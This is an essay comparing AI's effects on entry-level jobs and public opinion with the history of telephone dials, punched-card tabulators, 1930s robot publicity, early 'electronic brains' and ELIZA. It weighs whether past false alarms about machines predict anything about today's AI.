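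Rising interest rates are another possible cause, because they led many companies to cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect employment generally but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much in exposed occupations. In the August study, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but other changes that affected the same occupations, such as a surplus of graduates, could still have contributed.

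The 19 per cent gap concerns particular occupations, so it should be compared with the fall of 50 to 80 per cent in the number of young operators. Comparing it with the telephone study's finding that young women's employment hardly changed would make AI seem more harmful than the evidence shows. The closest equivalent to that study's employment rate is the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 at the ADP firms, which fell by about 2 per cent while every older age group grew. Even that could exaggerate the problem, because some young people may have found jobs at firms outside the sample.

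A clearer difference is who is affected. The telephone dial did most harm to women already working as operators, whereas AI so far seems to have affected people looking for their first job. The difference may not last, since a firm that hires no juniors will eventually run short of experienced staff, and AI may by then be able to do more of the senior work.

### Layoffs and freelance projects

Announced layoffs are a poor measure of this kind of change. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, but it misses graduates whom firms decided not to hire. The payroll data suggest that most of the effect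 has been on those graduates.

Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. AI is therefore creating work too, but someone who hoped to become a graphic designer may be unable or unwilling to take a building job. AT&T's dial equipment likewise created jobs for technicians, but these were mostly men.

The Remote Labor Index measures what AI could do if employers let it. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

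The share of projects that AI could complete rose from one in forty to 41.3 per cent within thirteen months. No clerk in 1930 saw a machine improve that quickly. This does not mean that AI can do 41.3 per cent of freelancers' work, because someone else had already written the briefs, and a client who gives every project to the agent must identify the inferior results, which make up more than half. Checking may take less skill than designing, but it is still work. The payroll records, which end in June 2026, also do not show how employers responded to this model.

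### From keypunching to data labelling

AI relies on people to prepare its data, much as tabulators relied on keypunch operators. To train a model to recognise pedestrians, for example, developers may need people to mark them in thousands of photographs. Other workers rate a chatbot's answers or filter out violent material. According to the Social Science Research Council, workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa earn less than $2 an hour for generating and labelling data, and companies often hire them for short tasks through online platforms.

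Casilli (2024) argues that this work remains largely unrecognised and underpaid, and compares it with older unrecognised labour such as housework. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) describes jobs that require judgement, emotional endurance and an understanding of context, but which the industry treats as routine, entry-level work. Finnish employers made a similar assumption about card punching, although they tested applicants carefully before giving them the work.

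Keypunch operators usually had more security than labellers. Juvonen's staff worked together for a public institution, and she stayed there until she retired. Many labellers have low pay and short contracts because of how companies organise the work, and a government or an employer could change both without changing the technology.

The two jobs also differ in whether the work improves the machine. A keypunch operator copied facts that somebody had already written down, and her work did not make the tabulator any better at punching cards. A labeller contributes a judgement, such as which of two answers is more helpful, and training adjusts the model so that it makes similar judgements itself. A labeller who does her job well therefore helps to make some of her own future work unnecessary, though developers may still need people for harder cases or new subjects.

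### If the machine can learn the new job too

*Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021) lists keypunch operator, truck driver and support representative among the occupations people created as machines took over older work. Weber expected AI to create new jobs too, if it advanced slowly enough for young people to train for them. One of the jobs he named was editing machine translations, which language models can now attempt.

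Feigenbaum and Gross explain the recovery after the introduction of dial telephones with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. When a machine takes over a task, the freed workers give employers a reason to invent new tasks for them. This works only if people have an advantage over machines in the new tasks. A telephone switch could only connect calls, so a doctor who wanted notes on his patients had to hire a stenographer. A language model can attempt the notes as soon as the doctor describes what he wants.

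This is the strongest reason to doubt that the past is a guide to AI's effect on work. But it doesn't mean everyone would become unemployed. If a system takes the doctor's notes for $5 a day, he might still employ a stenographer who accepted about the same, so wages could fall before the number of jobs did. Some work also requires a person who can take legal responsibility, or a body, as restaurant work does, and restaurants absorbed more of the young women than typing did. People might therefore stay in work but lose the better-paid office jobs that earlier generations moved into.

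So far, the evidence does not show that new tasks have stopped creating work for people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses, and employers in their data have adjusted hiring rather than base pay. But three and a half years is a short time, and for most of it AI agents could complete very few freelance projects.

Better data could settle much of this. Researchers could follow everyone who left education in 2023, across all employers and for at least ten years, as the telephone study followed the operators. If people who missed out on a first job in an exposed occupation earned about as much by 2033 as those who got one, the effect of AI would look much like that of the dial. Lasting losses in earnings would weaken the comparison, though a slow economy could also cause them. Researchers could also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, but this is harder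 than comparing Lawrence with Lowell, because firms often adopt AI for reasons related to their hiring plans.

The most direct test would be to record new tasks as they appear and measure how long employers keep paying people to do them. Typing, for example, kept women employed in offices for decades. If machines now took over new tasks within a year or two across many industries, the old pattern would have ended, even if unemployment stayed low for a while. Current statistics are badly suited to this test. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by experience and exposure to AI, but the study behind it sorts job titles into a list of occupations from 2010, so it counts new kinds of jobs under old categories.

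## Tabulators, robots and mechanical brains in the public eye, 1920 to 1945

Keypunch operators, who prepared the cards for tabulators, had a fair idea of what the machines could do, but most people in the 1920s and 1930s never saw one. They learned about supposedly thinking machines from newspapers, theatres and exhibitions, where humanoid robots got much of the attention. If people already saw the tabulator as a kind of thinking machine, then at least the public image of AI dates back to punched-card machines.

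### Chess players and artificial workers

People have built automata, machines that imitate living things, since antiquity. According to Riskin's *A short history of the early days of artificial intelligence* (2019), some automata began to do what they appeared to do in the eighteenth century. Jacques Vaucanson's mechanical flautist of the 1730s had bellows for lungs and could play a visitor's own flute. A boy made by the Jaquet-Droz family of Swiss clockmakers could write any message of up to forty characters. Other automata were partly fake. Vaucanson's duck seemed to digest corn, but he had loaded its droppings beforehand. The chess-playing Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, toured Europe and America with a series of human players hidden in its pedestal. Riskin thinks audiences knew it was a hoax but enjoyed the question of whether a machine could reason.

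Edgar Allan Poe tried to answer that question in 1836. He thought Babbage's Difference Engine was genuine, because calculation follows a fixed course, and the Turk was a fraud, because a chess player has to respond to an opponent. He was right about the Turk but wrong about machines in general, since any chess program responds to its opponent. His distinction still describes the tabulator fairly well, since its few responses to a result had to be wired in advance.

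The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took it from *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude. His robots are artificial people who replace human workers and eventually revolt. They contain no machinery. Their makers grow them in vats, and Riskin compares them to clones. Within a few years journalists were using the word for motorised machines with faces, and for some without.

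### Eric, the Televox and the Great Brass Brain

In 1928 an aluminium robot called Eric opened the Model Engineering Exhibition in London. Robert E. Martin described it in the American magazine Popular Science, and a New Zealand newspaper, the Manawatu Times, reprinted much of his article in January 1929 as *Mechanical Men*. Eric rose with a grinding noise, raised its arms for silence, and began its speech with "unaccustomed as I am to public speaking". An electric motor, electromagnets, pulleys and levers inside the body moved it, and a second motor under the platform made it stand and bow.

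Eric also answered questions, using instruments that Martin called a closely guarded secret of the inventor. The Auckland Star's *Mechanical Man* (1928) had already explained that a person would deliver the speech of the exhibition's robot by wireless, through a device in its throat. The answers presumably came the same way, which means that Eric, like the Turk, moved by real machinery but relied on a hidden person for anything that required thought.

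Martin's other examples were more useful. The Televox, from the electrical company Westinghouse, let people operate equipment by telephone. It converted the vibrations of a voice on the line into electrical oscillations, which set off a circuit at the other end. Three stood at the reservoirs that supplied Washington, and officials could phone them to learn the water's depth.

The US Coast and Geodetic Survey had a machine called the Great Brass Brain, which predicted tides years ahead. The height of the tide is roughly the sum of regular rises and falls, whose different rhythms depend on the movements of the moon and sun. The machine reproduced these rises and falls mechanically and added them together. It was 11 feet long and, according to Martin, did the work of 50 to 100 human computers, people who did such calculations by hand.

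Martin also wrote of the "mechanical brain" of the Product Integraph, which Vannevar Bush had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its central part resembled a household electricity meter, which continuously multiplies voltage by current and keeps a running total. If the voltage follows one curve and the current another, the meter totals their product over time. This total is the continuous version of the sums of products that statisticians were getting from punched cards. Martin said the machine solved in minutes problems that took an engineer a month to a year.

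Martin called all these machines robots. The most human-looking one did the least. Of the two he called brains, one looked like a cabinet and the other like a meter. He also imagined robot waiters, traffic policemen and nurses. He ended by citing an official of the Edison Company, who promised that people freed from drudgery need never fear unemployment "in a well-organised society" and would have leisure for a fuller life.

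### The campaign against "robot music"

On 21 October 1929, three days before the Wall Street crash began, the American Federation of Musicians ran a large advertisement in American newspapers that showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. Many of the union's members played in cinema orchestras, and films with recorded sound were putting them out of work. The union's president, Joseph Weber, estimated in Time's *Weber v. Robots* that 10,000 musicians were jobless. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) puts the number who had lost their jobs to recorded sound at 5,000, and says the union budgeted $500,000 for a campaign in 617 American and Canadian newspapers.

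The union's advertisements depicted recorded music as a robot, a metal man with bulging eyes, which was easier to hate than a reel of film. Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) quotes one advertisement complaining that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres. Other theatre musicians lost their jobs because a recorded performance could be copied cheaply, which did not require a machine that understood music.

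In early 1930 the advertisements included a form for joining the Music Defense League, and by March the union claimed that 1,785,229 people had joined in sixty days. Signing was easy, and audiences kept buying tickets for sound films. Newspaper editors were mostly sceptical. One in Wisconsin thought the robot's music was as good as what most local orchestras had provided, and one in Montana pointed out that it was cheaper and reached isolated towns. When the campaign ended in late 1931, the union had run 40 advertisements for an estimated $1.1 million. By then more than 80 per cent of the industry's musicians were out of work, according to Black Gate.

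*Non-Manufacturing Industries*, a chapter on mechanisation from the National Bureau of Economic Research, confirms that sound films sharply reduced work for theatre musicians, although they created jobs for projectionists. It calls the change swift and revolutionary. The musicians' experience was therefore a poor guide to how machines were affecting clerks, whose numbers were still growing.

Other people promised prosperity from robots, or from machines in general. The Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to replace politicians, put a robot on a magazine cover and offered a choice between thirty million unemployed and a guaranteed income of $20,000 for every family. In March 1931 Walter Gifford, the president of AT&T, predicted "a social and industrial Utopia" while his company was replacing its telephone operators with dials. Slate remarks that people who foresaw a glorious future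 after the Depression tended to be well off.

### The robot that shot its inventor

In September 1932, American newspapers reported that a robot called Alpha had shot its English inventor, Harry May. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the dramatic version, in which the two-ton machine stood up without a command, stepped forward and fired a bullet that shattered the bones in May's hand, and May then said he had always expected it to turn on him.

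May had actually burned his hand. The King Country Chronicle's *Shot by Robot* (1932) reported that he was loading a blank cartridge at an exhibition in Brighton when the gun went off. The robot, Alpha, normally warned him at this point in the show that it would blow his hand off, so the threat it was making when the accident happened was part of the script. May, for whom the accident was excellent publicity, suggested that a remark from the audience might have affected the mechanism, and said he would carry on because otherwise Alpha would have "become my master".

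Alpha probably could not have made the walk across the room. When Macy's department store in New York exhibited it in 1934, it sat on a platform with its feet bolted down, according to Time's *Robot*. May told the magazine that Alpha's circuits responded to changes in the pitch of a voice. *Alpha* (2013), an entry in an online history of robots, dismisses this as showmanship and concludes that a hidden assistant almost certainly operated the machine.

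The story is weaker evidence of how much people in the Depression feared machines than it is often taken to be. Slate quotes two editorials that compared Alpha with Frankenstein's monster, one from Louisiana and one by Bruce Catton in an Ohio newspaper a day later. Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* reproduces the Louisiana editorial in full, and it contains the passage Slate quotes from Catton almost word for word. Both newspapers presumably printed the same syndicated article, so the two editorials are evidence of only one writer's opinion.

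Catton also suggested a different reason for the story's appeal. He called tales of mechanical monsters the modern ghost story, and people can enjoy a ghost story without being afraid to go home. Comic strips, however, suggest that the mood darkened. Steve Carper, a historian of popular culture, found that early strips made fun of single robots that failed in amusing ways, but from the mid-1930s the heroes faced armies of robots.

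### "Mechanical brain workers"

Journalists were comparing card machines to people before the word "robot" existed. *A Human Census Machine*, which another New Zealand newspaper printed in November 1919, described a tabulator that the US Census Bureau had developed for its next count. The machine took 390 cards a minute. According to the report, people called it human because it did calculations that would "stump the human brain" and that an army of brains would need a lifetime to finish. This explanation is strange because it mentions only what people can't do. In August 1919, The Age in Melbourne wrote of machines that could count, sort and add in a way "seemingly bordering on the miraculous", according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics.

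The Auckland Star's *Machine with Brains* (1922) used similar language about the punched-card machines at New Zealand's railway headquarters in Wellington. A visitor found them "positively uncanny", and the reporter called them mechanical brain workers. Most of the article was about accounts. The railways could now produce national figures for 46 classes instead of seven. Ten operators ran the equipment, and the larger stations needed fewer staff, which the reporter mentioned as one of the benefits. Although the machines were replacing clerks, the article has none of the alarm that the musicians later tried to create.

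Manufacturers encouraged comparisons between machines and the human brain. The Hauraki Plains Gazette's *Machines That Think* (1927) reported that a leading exhibitor at a London exhibition of office equipment called some of the machines the closest thing yet to the human brain. The article's main example was a calculator that locked its keys when the operator made a mistake.

The New York World made the most extravagant claim when it reported that new machines in Benjamin Wood's statistical laboratory at Columbia University had "the mental power of 100 skilled mathematicians". Columbia University's *The Columbia Difference Tabulator 1931* reproduces part of the article. The clipping is dated 1920, which must be wrong because the laboratory did not open until 1929. The article probably describes a special tabulator that IBM delivered in 1931, or a prototype of it. The Mathematical Association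 of America dates the machine to 1929.

One of the machines could calculate powers up to the tenth. The method of differences, which Babbage had planned to mechanise, can do this with addition alone. Each new square takes two additions, each new cube three, and so on up to ten for a tenth power. IBM's machine had ten counters that could pass totals to one another.

De Prony's least educated workers could have done all of these additions, so the "mental power" was a large amount of clerical power, valuable to researchers who could not afford the clerks. Wood himself told the newspaper only that statistical work would become more accurate, much faster and cheaper.

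### The eye and the punching room

Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, supplied the punched cards for Germany's census of June 1933, a few months after Hitler came to power. Its poster advertising punched cards showed a huge eye above a card and made no reference to brains or robots. Ptak (2011), a dealer in old science books, describes the eye as all-seeing and absorbing the card's information. *Advertisement by the Dehomag Company for Hollerith Punch Cards* (German History in Documents and Images) connects the poster with the word *Übersicht*, a survey or overview, and argues that surveying the population took on a new meaning in a police state that sought total control.

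Anyone who looks at the poster now is likely to think of what that state went on to do. A business customer in 1933 may have seen only a promise of a clear view of his stock and sales. Either way, the company was offering to show the customer more and leave the thinking to him. One poster cannot show how the whole industry advertised, but its picture was closer to what a tabulator did than a robot would have been.

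In *The Salaried Masses* (1930), a study of Berlin's office workers, the German journalist Siegfried Kracauer described a visit to a modern company where young women punched cards. The manager explained that they punched for only six hours a day and did other office work for two, to avoid overtiring them. Kracauer observed that so much mental work had gone into the equipment that the women who operated it hardly needed to know anything. He attributed the intelligence to the people who had designed the system rather than to the machine, as the newspapers did.

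### When tabulators became robots

By 1931 newspapers were calling tabulators robots as well as brains. *Robot Clerk*, which the Auckland Star printed that March, announced that 250 "Robot, super-clerks", officially called sorter-counter-printers, would help with the British census. It said that the Robot "cannot go wrong" and that an inquirer could learn from it how many chimney sweeps lived in Wigan. The Manawatu Standard had printed a shorter version, *Robot Clerks* (1931), two weeks earlier, so this too was one story in two newspapers.

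In the United States, Taylor's syndicated 1931 series *Machines That Are Almost Human* covered similar machines. Taylor told readers that the census tabulators could find, for example, all the married men under 35 who owned a car worth less than $1,200, and assured them that the government was not compiling mailing lists. In his column on the adding machine, he called it one of the most famous robots, but added that it looked nothing like a person, could not think for itself and only obeyed instructions.

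A newspaper report on the Australian census of 1933 shows how little the language of robots revealed about the work. *Robot Machines*, published in the Christchurch *Star* in February 1935, credited the tabulators with "robot-like intelligence" and "uncanny speed", although girls fed the cards in by hand. According to the article, each of the 6.6 million personal cards had to go through the machines about 100 times, and the office could put through four million a week. At that rate the work would take 165 weeks, or just over three years, which is consistent with the staff's expectation of about three more years of work.

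By the early 1930s, then, newspapers were calling tabulators robots, but the fear of robots had not clearly spread to tabulators. None of these reports has a tabulator turn against its operators, and their tone is amused or admiring. "Robot" had also become a loose term for anything automatic. In January 1936 the Ashburton Guardian (1936) used it for a push-button device in Wellington's main post office that made a printed card pop up. A newspaper reader who saw a tabulator called a robot would therefore not necessarily have associated it with Alpha.

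The evidence on tabulators is also limited in other ways. Many of the reports come from New Zealand's free archive of digitised newspapers, and some of those were reprints from abroad. Searching for "robot" or "brain" also misses articles that described a tabulator as ordinary office equipment, which may have been far more common. Readers could find the comparison in newspapers from 1919 onwards, but the reports do not show how many took it seriously. In Finland, Suominen found "electric brains" alongside robots only after the war.

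The humanoid robot almost certainly reached more people than the card machines, which counted populations and kept railway accounts. Tens of millions of Americans saw it in the musicians' advertisements. The two came closest to meeting in October 1944, when the American Weekly, a newspaper supplement, introduced the Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator, an electromechanical machine that IBM had built for Harvard. The article compared it with two women at desk calculators and with Albert Einstein with a pencil, paper and a pipe. Ptak admits to not understanding the comparison. The women did the same kind of work as the machine, but the "giant brains" of the post-war headlines would more often call Einstein to mind.

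## From giant brains to chatbots: what do repeated hopes and fears prove?

When American engineers showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946, newspapers called it an electronic brain, a wizard and a man-made robot brain. Journalists had already used such language for tabulators and the robots of the 1930s, and they kept using it for later computers. People who distrust today's claims about AI often cite this record. They argue that the public has heard many times that machines would soon think or put everyone out of work, so the latest warnings are probably hype too. The strength of that argument depends on what people predicted and why it did not happen.

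### Faster than a shell

At the demonstration, ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 the shell would have needed to reach its target. The same calculation took human computers three days. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles, and argues that such headlines shaped the public's idea of computers for decades. But headlines show only what newspapers printed, and readers may have understood "brain" as a figure of speech, like "wizard".

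Some people objected at the time to calling computers brains. The British physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, described it in Nature as a calculating machine. When the London Times reported on his article under the headline "An Electronic Brain", he wrote to the editor to complain. Other British newspapers kept using the phrase.

The machines' makers had encouraged it. IBM's president had insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make the Harvard calculator of 1944 look futuristic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, ENIAC's engineers presented their machine as autonomous and intelligent and kept the six women who operated it out of view.

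Simos, Konstantis and colleagues (2022), in *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power*, trace the habit of calling machines intelligent back to before electronics, when people described even slide rules and interwar electrical network analysers that way. These descriptions made the people who worked with the devices, often women, seem like unskilled attendants whom a machine could replace. People later called the first electronic computers "thinking" and "brainy" too. If Simos and colleagues are right, the word "brain" is a poor guide to a machine's capability, because it partly reflected how little credit the operators received.

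### A machine with a mentality of four

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, made the most serious attempt to defend the word. In *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, Berkeley (1949) defined thinking by behaviour, because nobody knew how a human brain adds 2 and 3. He argued that we would say a dog could think if it could add numbers and tell us the answers. He also counted reading a signpost and picking a road as thinking, along with looking up an address on a map. Machines could already do all of these things with numbers, so Berkeley concluded that they could think.

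Berkeley defined a mechanical brain as a machine that handles information, passes it between its own parts without human help, and has flexible control over the order of its operations. Machines that handled information were more than 2,000 years old, but Berkeley thought the other two properties were new and made "a deep break with the past". A tabulator room would not meet his definition, because people carried the cards from machine to machine. Yet his account also supports the case for continuity, because he wrote that a remarkable change had begun in the 1920s, when machines started to perform whole chains of operations, and his examples included punched-card machinery as well as the dial telephone.

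Berkeley designed a machine called Simon, after Simple Simon, to show how little a mechanical brain needed. It handled only the numbers 0 to 3, so he gave it a "mentality" of four. Each number was stored in two relays, which could be on or off, and both were on for 3. To add 1 and 2, the user punched the code for "add" and the two numbers into one paper tape, and four instructions into another. The first three instructions copied the operation and the numbers into the computing part of the machine. The fourth copied the result to two light bulbs, which both lit up to show 3.

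Simon could also reverse the sign of a number, compare two numbers, and select one of two numbers according to whether a statement was true, but it could not select between two sets of instructions. The selectors in a tabulator did much the same. Simon differed from a tabulator mainly in reading its instructions from a tape instead of a plugboard, so Berkeley's distinction between thinking machines and older ones was rather slight.

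Berkeley wrote that no mechanical brain could yet think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all its own instructions, or perceive a complex situation and interpret it. A fox could do all four, he wrote, and he expected machines to manage most of them eventually. By 2026, AI agents were choosing their own next steps and finding the key ideas for some proofs, so this forecast has held up better than the definition. *Behind Giant Brains* (1957), in Radio & Television News, called "giant brains" Berkeley's "much abused term".

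### Keeping the word for harder things

The founders of AI disagreed with Berkeley's view, which implied that every computer running a payroll was thinking. In *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh argues that AI began as a retreat from this radical idea. Herbert Simon, who first learned about computers from Berkeley's book, believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll or solved a differential equation numerically. The goals in John McCarthy's proposal for the 1956 summer project likewise included language, abstraction and problems "now reserved for humans".

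AI was thus founded on a claimed break with data processing, though the same computer could do both. Its founders chose to reserve the word "thought" for programs that were hard to write and that did things people like themselves were good at.

As a result, a task stopped counting as AI whenever ordinary methods caught up with it. Chess programs on a phone can now beat grandmasters, but Haigh notes that we have responded by agreeing that chess does not need intelligence. In 1968 a team programming a robot called Shakey published a method for finding the best route between two points. It became a standard tool, and few people who follow directions on a phone would call the route-finding AI.

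Supporters of continuity can use this to argue that the break between AI and data processing was a matter of labels from the start. Supporters of a break can reply that AI's record looks worse than it was because people stopped counting its successes. Anyone who lists AI's broken promises should also count the promises that came true after people had lost interest in them.

### Cartoons and testimony to Congress

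Office workers of the 1950s had a more practical worry, that computers would replace them. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of Charles Yood, a historian who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about computers in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss tells an employee to stop thinking because the firm has an electronic brain for that. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, an engineer installs a computer in a television network's research department and promises that it will only help the staff. The computer then fires all of them, along with the head of the network and the engineer, who isn't on the payroll.

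Companies unintentionally added to the anxiety. Before ordering a computer, they sent in specialists to study which tasks they could automate, and clerks who had to explain their routine work to a stranger concluded that their jobs were at risk. Managers promised that nobody would lose their job, but few clerks believed them.

Manufacturers had sold computers in the 1950s with talk of a break with the past, and now they had to calm people down. The industry ran a large public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. A 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies seemed to support its case. Of some 2,800 employees affected by a large new computer, only nine were laid off. Yood considers the figure a little misleading, since some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they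 married or became pregnant. Counting layoffs missed these changes, much as it misses the graduates whom firms have not hired since ChatGPT was released.

Yood also suggests that the image of the giant brain was perhaps the biggest reason computers took so long to reach their potential. This is harder to accept, because the image did not stop companies from rushing to order large computers. Yood's other explanations are more convincing. The early machines could do little beyond simple jobs such as payroll, and even routine business decisions depended on personal dealings that nobody knew how to program. Senior executives also resisted handing their data to the young managers who ran the computers.

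Burck (1964) wrote in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* that people had three main fears: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become clever enough to humiliate most of humanity, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions. He dismissed the fear about jobs. On intelligence, he relied largely on Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program was by then beating its author. Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, said that a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how, and that people would therefore always have to understand more than the machine did.

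Experts who offered reassurance could be careless too. Burck repeated an estimate that copying a brain's ten billion cells would cost a billion billion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. Even if every cell had 10,000 connections, the highest number he mentioned, the total at those prices would be about a trillion dollars, a millionth of the estimate.

### "Do not fold, spindle or mutilate"

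The punched card gave people a different reason to dislike machines. In the mid-1950s, cards still brought in about a fifth of IBM's revenue, according to IBM, and companies had begun sending them to the public as bills. A machine could then read each card when the customer returned it with a payment. Customers, unlike trained clerks, might fold a card or stick it on a spindle, the spike on which people kept paid bills, so companies printed a warning against doing so. Versions of the warning date from the 1930s, when the University of Iowa told students not to fold or bend their registration cards, according to the historian Steven Lubar, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily.

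In 1964 students at the University of California formed the Free Speech Movement to defend political activity on campus. The university registered students with punched cards, and the protesters turned the cards into a symbol of the "system" and of alienation, according to the website Parallel Narratives. One of the movement's texts was titled *Do Not Fold, Bend, Mutilate or Spindle*. *Time* later contrasted this with the 1950s, when people welcomed the cards as a sign that machines would take over tedious work. Lubar observes in *Do Not Fold, Spindle or Mutilate* that the phrase and the feelings behind it outlasted the cards.

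The students objected to an institution that handled people as uniform records, and were not afraid that the machine could think. Punched cards did handle people this way. A census card of 1890 could describe a blacksmith only in categories someone had already chosen. The same objection applies to a program that scores loan applicants. It is probably the best example of a public attitude that passed from the tabulator to AI, and it does not depend on imagining the machine as a robot or a brain.

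The protests also came more than seventy years after Hollerith's census, when the technology was well past its peak. People turned against the card after they started receiving it in the post. Public feeling is therefore weak evidence of when a technology changed, because it may depend more on when people first had to deal with the technology.

### What ELIZA showed

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines could think with whether one could pass for a human in written conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum's simple 1966 program ELIZA exposed a weakness in this idea, because people confided in it. *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* (Uenuma, 2026) recounts how Weizenbaum concluded that such programs could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" and spent much of his life warning the public about AI.

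People's reactions to ELIZA are good evidence that people will see a mind where there is none. The impression that today's chatbots understand us is therefore very weak evidence by itself that they do. But the people who talked to ELIZA would presumably have had the same impression of a machine that did understand them, so their mistake does not show what a different program can do.

### American opinion in 2026

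By 2026 many Americans were worried about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

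Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It was fairly easy to count as concerned, since the question asked about a potential threat and 35 of those 73 points came from people who were only "somewhat" concerned. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. The fear of a machine turning on its maker, which sold so many newspapers in 1932, was therefore the less common one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans also optimistic about what AI would do for science, and more inclined to slow AI down than to stop it.

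These attitudes differ in some ways from the older ones. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 92 per cent of adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, but only about a quarter thought computers took more jobs than they created. So most people in the 1970s did not expect the disaster that sceptics now say people always expect.

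Opinion does not follow the technology closely either. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figure was 61 per cent among liberals and 44 per cent among conservatives. Both groups had seen the same improvements in AI, so something else, probably politics, explains the difference.

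The industry's position has changed more than the public's. In the 1950s it told Congress that there was nothing to fear. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown. A sceptic may suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in these leaders.

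### Eight false alarms and a ninth

The argument that fears about AI are another false alarm relies on a long record of similar fears. *Working with Machines*, by Ahnert, Griffin and Lawrence, introduces a history of industrial Britain that they and their colleagues wrote with the help of machine learning. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the last year of their project, and the reaction seemed familiar to them. People had also predicted a future without work when steam-powered machines replaced hand labour, when mass production arrived, and when factories adopted robots. In 1964, Burck wrote that the computer made humanity's ancient fears more real than any earlier invention had, so the claim that this time is different is about as old as AI.

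A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offers one way to estimate how much such a record should count. If something has failed to happen *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). After eight failed predictions of mass unemployment, the ninth would have one chance in ten of coming true. This is the sceptics' best argument, because it does not require them to understand how AI works, and someone who had used the rule to dismiss such predictions since 1811, when English textile workers began smashing machines, would have been right every time.

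The rule assumes, however, that the cases are alike and that we know nothing else about the new one. Suppose that AI has a property five times as common among machines that can cause mass unemployment as among ordinary machines. The odds then go from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, and the chance rises from 10 to about 36 per cent. The result could be higher or lower, because the five is invented. The two sides should be arguing about the size of that number, which a history of past predictions cannot supply.

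A better way to use the record is to ask why each prediction failed and whether that reason still holds. Samuel's reason was that a machine had to be told exactly how to do everything. That was broadly true of computers in 1964, though his own program adjusted itself with practice. It is not true of neural networks, whose developers often do not know how they produce their results. Haigh, who is sceptical of hype, calls today's systems "a profound break" with the methods behind earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI. The disappointments of rule-based programs are therefore weak evidence about language models.

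Some of Yood's reasons have held up better than others. Computers are no longer too weak for anything beyond payroll, and a language model can follow some of the untidy human dealings that nobody in the 1950s could program. But executives still guard their authority, and firms still take years to reorganise. So the old record is still a fair guide to how slowly organisations change, but a poor guide to what computers will be able to do.

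Many of the failed hopes also came true, but decades late. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years later, and computers took nearly seventy years to discover theorems that nobody could dismiss. Marvin Minsky told Fortune in 1964 that a machine might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard. It took more than fifty years. Concluding in 1975 that machines would never do these things would have been a larger mistake than believing either man's forecast, even though an investor who believed them would have lost money.

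Not all the fears were false. The theatre musicians of 1929 did lose their work. Ahnert and colleagues point out that the social scientists who predicted a society without jobs in the 1970s and 1980s were wrong about jobs but right that the loss of industry would devastate many communities. John Stuart Mill complained that Victorian machinery had let more people live "the same life of drudgery and imprisonment", but he was not predicting unemployment. The record looks like an unbroken run of errors only if one counts every worry about machines as a forecast that work would end.

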